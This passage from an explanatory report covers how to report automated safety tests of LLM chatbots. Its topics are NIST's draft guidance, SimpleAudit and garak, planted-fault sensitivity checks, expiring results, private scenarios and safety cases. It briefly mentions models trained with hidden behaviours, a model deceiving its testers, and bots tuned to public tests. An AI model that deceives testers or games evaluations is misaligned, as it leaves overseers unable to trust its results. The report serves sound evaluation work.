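Reports should also count the worst failures separately. SimpleAudit, for example, gives each scenario a severity from 0 (critical) to 4 (pass), converts the average to a score out of 100, and reports the share of critical failures beside it. When Gautam and colleagues compared the largest versions of two models for Norwegian public services, Borealis failed critically in 15.3 percent of scenarios and Gemma 3 in 22.8 percent. A report that named only the better model would leave out how often that model still failed critically.

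### What NIST asks evaluators to report

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, has drafted voluntary guidance on such reports. NIST announced the draft, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on January 30, 2026, and asked for comments by the end of March. The draft is for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI systems. The International Network still linked to the draft in its guidance that July.

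*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST's draft recommends that evaluators document what they are measuring and how they will use the results. They should also give confidence intervals or standard errors, and make no claim broader than the test supports. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft says evaluators should consider publishing results for individual test items as well as totals, and it lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. It also warns that the statistics may not account for changes in prompt format or the test environment.

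A companion document from NIST, AI 800-3, separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A developer who sees a passing result usually wants to know the second. Suppose a model always passes the same 95 of 100 questions and always fails the other five. Every rerun gives 95 percent, so its score on those 100 questions has no uncertainty. But as an estimate of its accuracy on the wider population, 95 percent has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and reruns won't reduce that.

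The Princeton researchers, who had tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, wanted the draft to go further. They recommend running each task several times, because agents with the same average score can fail in different ways. One may always fail the same tasks, which a developer can fix or block, while another fails different tasks each time, so the developer can't predict its failures. They also recommend reporting how severe the failures are. When they used a language model to check transcripts from a customer-service test, they found that the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which the final scores alone would not have shown.

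This guidance only partly fits safety checks. NIST's draft concentrates on what models can do, although it notes that many of its practices apply to other properties. The International Network's document excludes red-teaming, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. These exclusions cover most of the safety checks a chatbot developer would run. The advice to state uncertainty and scope still makes sense for those checks, but neither document sets a standard that a buyer could demand.

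### Confidence intervals and minimum grades in garak

Some scanners already include parts of a bounded report. By default, garak prints a 95 percent confidence interval around an attack success rate when it has at least 30 results. It calculates the interval with the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results many times and measures how much the rate varies.

The bootstrap has a serious weakness when every result is clean. With 100 such results, every new sample drawn from them is clean too, so the plain method gives an interval from 0 to 0 percent. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 3 percent for the same data. Unless a scanner treats this case separately, its interval will have zero width when a developer is most likely to feel reassured. If nobody has measured the judge's errors, the interval is too narrow in other cases as well, because it doesn't account for them.

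Garak gives a group the lowest grade of any test in it, which keeps a bad result visible only if that test ran. Suppose six attack sets receive grades of 5, 5, 4, 4, 5 and 1, so the group gets a 1. If the team drops the last set because it is slow, the group's grade rises to 4. Removing a test can never lower the minimum, so a team that relies on minimum grades also needs a fixed list of planned tests, with any missing ones marked as missing.

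### Testing the check with planted faults

Most reports of a passing result omit the check's sensitivity, meaning the share of deliberately planted faults it detects. This is the most useful number they could add. Gautam and colleagues published sensitivity figures for each of their three checks on SimpleAudit.

The first test compared ordinary models with copies that had their refusals removed, using ten runs of each. The AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 1.00 with the stronger auditors and judges.

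Next, they varied the target (the model under test), the auditor and the judge to see which affected the score most. They used partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation a factor explains once the other factors' effects are set aside, so the values can add up to more than 1. The value was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. The scores therefore depended mainly on the target, but the auditor had enough effect that two teams using different auditors shouldn't compare their scores.

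The last step was to repeat the test. For ordinary models, the score from a single run differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on average, on a 100-point scale. With nine runs, the gap fell to 0.9 points, partly because the researchers drew the nine runs from the same ten that made up the average. If single runs vary this much, the ten-run average itself is probably uncertain by about 3 points.

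The smallest judge tested, with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), gave a "low" or "pass" rating to 44 percent of the cases that GPT-5 had rated high or critical. Two larger judges did so for about 10 percent of these cases, and GPT-5 itself did so for 4 percent when it rated them again. A team that chose the smallest judge to save money would miss nearly half of the severe failures.

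GPT-5 is not a perfect reference, though, and the International Network recommends comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights group, supports this with an example in its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The group tested whether language models steer homebuyers by race. Staff who read the raw data found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed.

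Validation of this kind is fairly cheap. Simula's *SimpleAudit* estimates that a run of eight five-turn scenarios with OpenAI models costs $1 to $2, so ten runs would cost $10 to $20. It also advises users to report scores with their uncertainty, the rate of critical failures, and the auditor and judge. But its basic example runs the audit once, and another example prints a score out of 100 and the number of scenarios passed. Users who copy these examples will get the kind of score that the researchers found could easily be 8 points off.

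Removing a model's refusals is also a crude fault, and a check that detects it may still miss a bot that invents a refund policy. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the way they trained a hidden behaviour into a model strongly affected how hard it was to find, so any published sensitivity figure should come with a description of the planted fault and the number of trials. The number of trials matters because a check that finds ten out of ten faults could still have a true sensitivity as low as 74 percent. A scanner's maker could also tune it to find the published faults, so the faults need to change from time to time.

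### Results that expire

A test result describes one version of an application, so it should expire when that version changes. A build server can enforce this with a fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's name, the instructions, the tools, the scenarios and the judge. If any of these changes, so does the code, and the server marks the old result as expired. Gautam and colleagues apply the same principle to the test itself, counting it as a new test when its scenario list, auditor or judge changes.

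A fingerprint won't detect every change. A provider may update a rented model without changing its name, so results also need an expiry date. Developers may also assume that a result still holds when they switch to a compressed version of a model, which is cheaper to run. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited 17 published claims that a compressed model performs about as well as the original. It found no common reporting standard, and noted that a claim can be correct even if its evaluation doesn't support it. Developers need to rerun a safety test after such a switch before claiming that the result still holds.

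NFHA warns that a test also stops working if the provider retires the judge model, and recommends planning for a replacement. The replacement may grade very differently. In *Beyond fabrication*, a second judge passed twice as many submissions as the first, although both ranked the groups of AI vendors in the same order. Before switching, a team should have the old and new judges grade the same saved transcripts, so that it doesn't mistake a more lenient judge for a safer application.

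By Simula's estimates, ten runs of 24 five-turn scenarios cost $30 to $60, so a team that edits its instructions 20 times a month and reruns the scenarios after each edit would spend $600 to $1,200 a month. It could instead run a short regression test after each edit and the full set after a change of model or tool. Labeling an expired result "not tested since the last change" is also better than automatically blocking the release, because blocking would give a team with a valid result and a newly discovered security hole a reason to delay the repair.

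The Box Commons says in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that NIST's draft gives no guidance on when to repeat an evaluation. The Box Commons has an interest in repeated testing because it promotes independent credentials for AI agents, but the missing guidance matters to anyone who relies on an old result.

### Private scenarios and who keeps them

Developers can't train on or tune to scenarios they can't see, and models are less likely to recognise them. The International Network recommends keeping questions or answers private for this reason. A private test can also reveal that someone has tuned a bot to the public test.

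Even private scenarios need replacing, because developers learn a little from every score they receive. A tester with 200 scenarios might replace 50 each quarter and measure changes on the 150 that remain. Writing good replacements takes expert time, and the new scenarios may be harder or easier than the old ones. Limiting how many versions a company can submit also helps.

Scenarios can also leak during the test, because anyone who runs them on a model hosted by another company sends them to that company. Testers can avoid this by running the model on their own computers, as SimpleAudit allows, but only if they can download it. Alternatively, developers can submit their models to a sealed environment. NIST (2026) launched a programme of this kind, the AI Technology Evaluation, which tests volunteers' models on data they haven't seen.

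According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency will publish the results, but they aren't an endorsement and shouldn't be expected to carry over to new data or tasks. The first tasks concern quantum devices, genomics and video, so the programme shows how sealed testing can work but doesn't test safety.

The body that keeps the scenarios shouldn't sell the product under test, because it could train the product on them, even by accident. OpenAI owns Promptfoo and sells models that Promptfoo's users test, so it would be a poor choice to keep a secret test of those models. Gautam and colleagues argue that a tool for choosing between models is more credible if none of their vendors controls it. Anthropic handed over Petri for the same reason, although Petri's scenarios are public. A body that doesn't sell the product can still have a conflict of interest. TRUSTe, for example, depended on fees from the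 websites it certified. Public funding avoids this conflict but costs taxpayers money.

Outsiders can't check a private test for defects. Researchers found the defects in Terminal-Bench because they could inspect its tasks. The keeper of a private test can publish the test's method, a few sample scenarios and its sensitivity to planted faults, and let a second independent body examine the rest. The keeper can also publish a cryptographic hash of the scenarios, a code that would change if anyone altered them. Once the keeper retires and releases the scenarios, anyone can confirm that they match the hash. Until then, outsiders have to trust the keeper, so using a private test alongside a public one is safer than replacing the public one.

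### Where a test result fits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and railways. They break the main claim into smaller ones and give the evidence and assumptions behind each. For the shop's chatbot, the main claim might be that it doesn't reveal one customer's orders to another.

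| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The database gives the bot only the logged-in customer's orders | A review of the access rules and direct attempts to get around them | The bot using an administrator's account |
| The bot has no other source of order data | A complete list of its tools and files | A new tool that reads the staff mailbox |
| The bot behaves as these two claims predict | No failures in 100 trials, with the judge and version named | A judge that misses leaks, or kinds of request that nobody tried |

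By themselves, 100 clean trials are compatible with 1,500 leaks in 50,000 conversations about orders. In this argument, the database rule provides most of the protection, and the trials can reveal mistakes in the rule or the list of tools. If the bot had access to everyone's orders and only an instruction not to reveal them, the trials would be the only support for the claim, and 100 would be far too few. The table also shows why adding a new tool matters even if every test still passes.

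A safety case takes skilled work, and the people who write it usually want it to succeed, so someone independent should look for flaws in the argument. A British military Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Some claims about AI also have no good evidence yet. For example, if a safety case depends on a model not deceiving its testers, current lie detectors can't support that claim with high confidence.

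### Caveats and small teams

Users may ignore all these qualifications. Garak's developers warn users not to rely on its single score, yet they created the score because users wanted one. A data scientist who found no threshold in Microsoft's fairness toolkit took one from IBM's. The Box Commons says that NIST's draft addresses technical readers, although insurers and other non-specialists increasingly use test results. No experiment seems to have tested whether developers make better decisions with a bounded statement than with a green tick, although it would be easy to give two groups the same results in different forms and compare their decisions.

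Building the limits into the software is therefore safer than relying on people to read them. A check could have three outcomes: failures found, no failures in the completed tests, and too few tests completed. If 60 of 100 tests time out, the check would return the third outcome and stop the build. The tool's maker would have to choose a minimum, such as 95 completed tests out of 100 planned, and make it the default.

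Small teams need a simple answer. A five-person company with a booking assistant won't write a full safety case or maintain secret scenarios. But a result such as "no failures in 100 trials of five attack types, refunds not tested" still fits on one line and shows what to test next. The scanner's maker can measure the judges' sensitivity once and publish it for everyone.

The team can also plant a fault. It can make a test copy of the bot's instructions, delete the line that forbids revealing other customers' bookings, confirm by hand that the bot now reveals one, and run the check. If the check still passes, the team knows that a pass doesn't rule out that failure.
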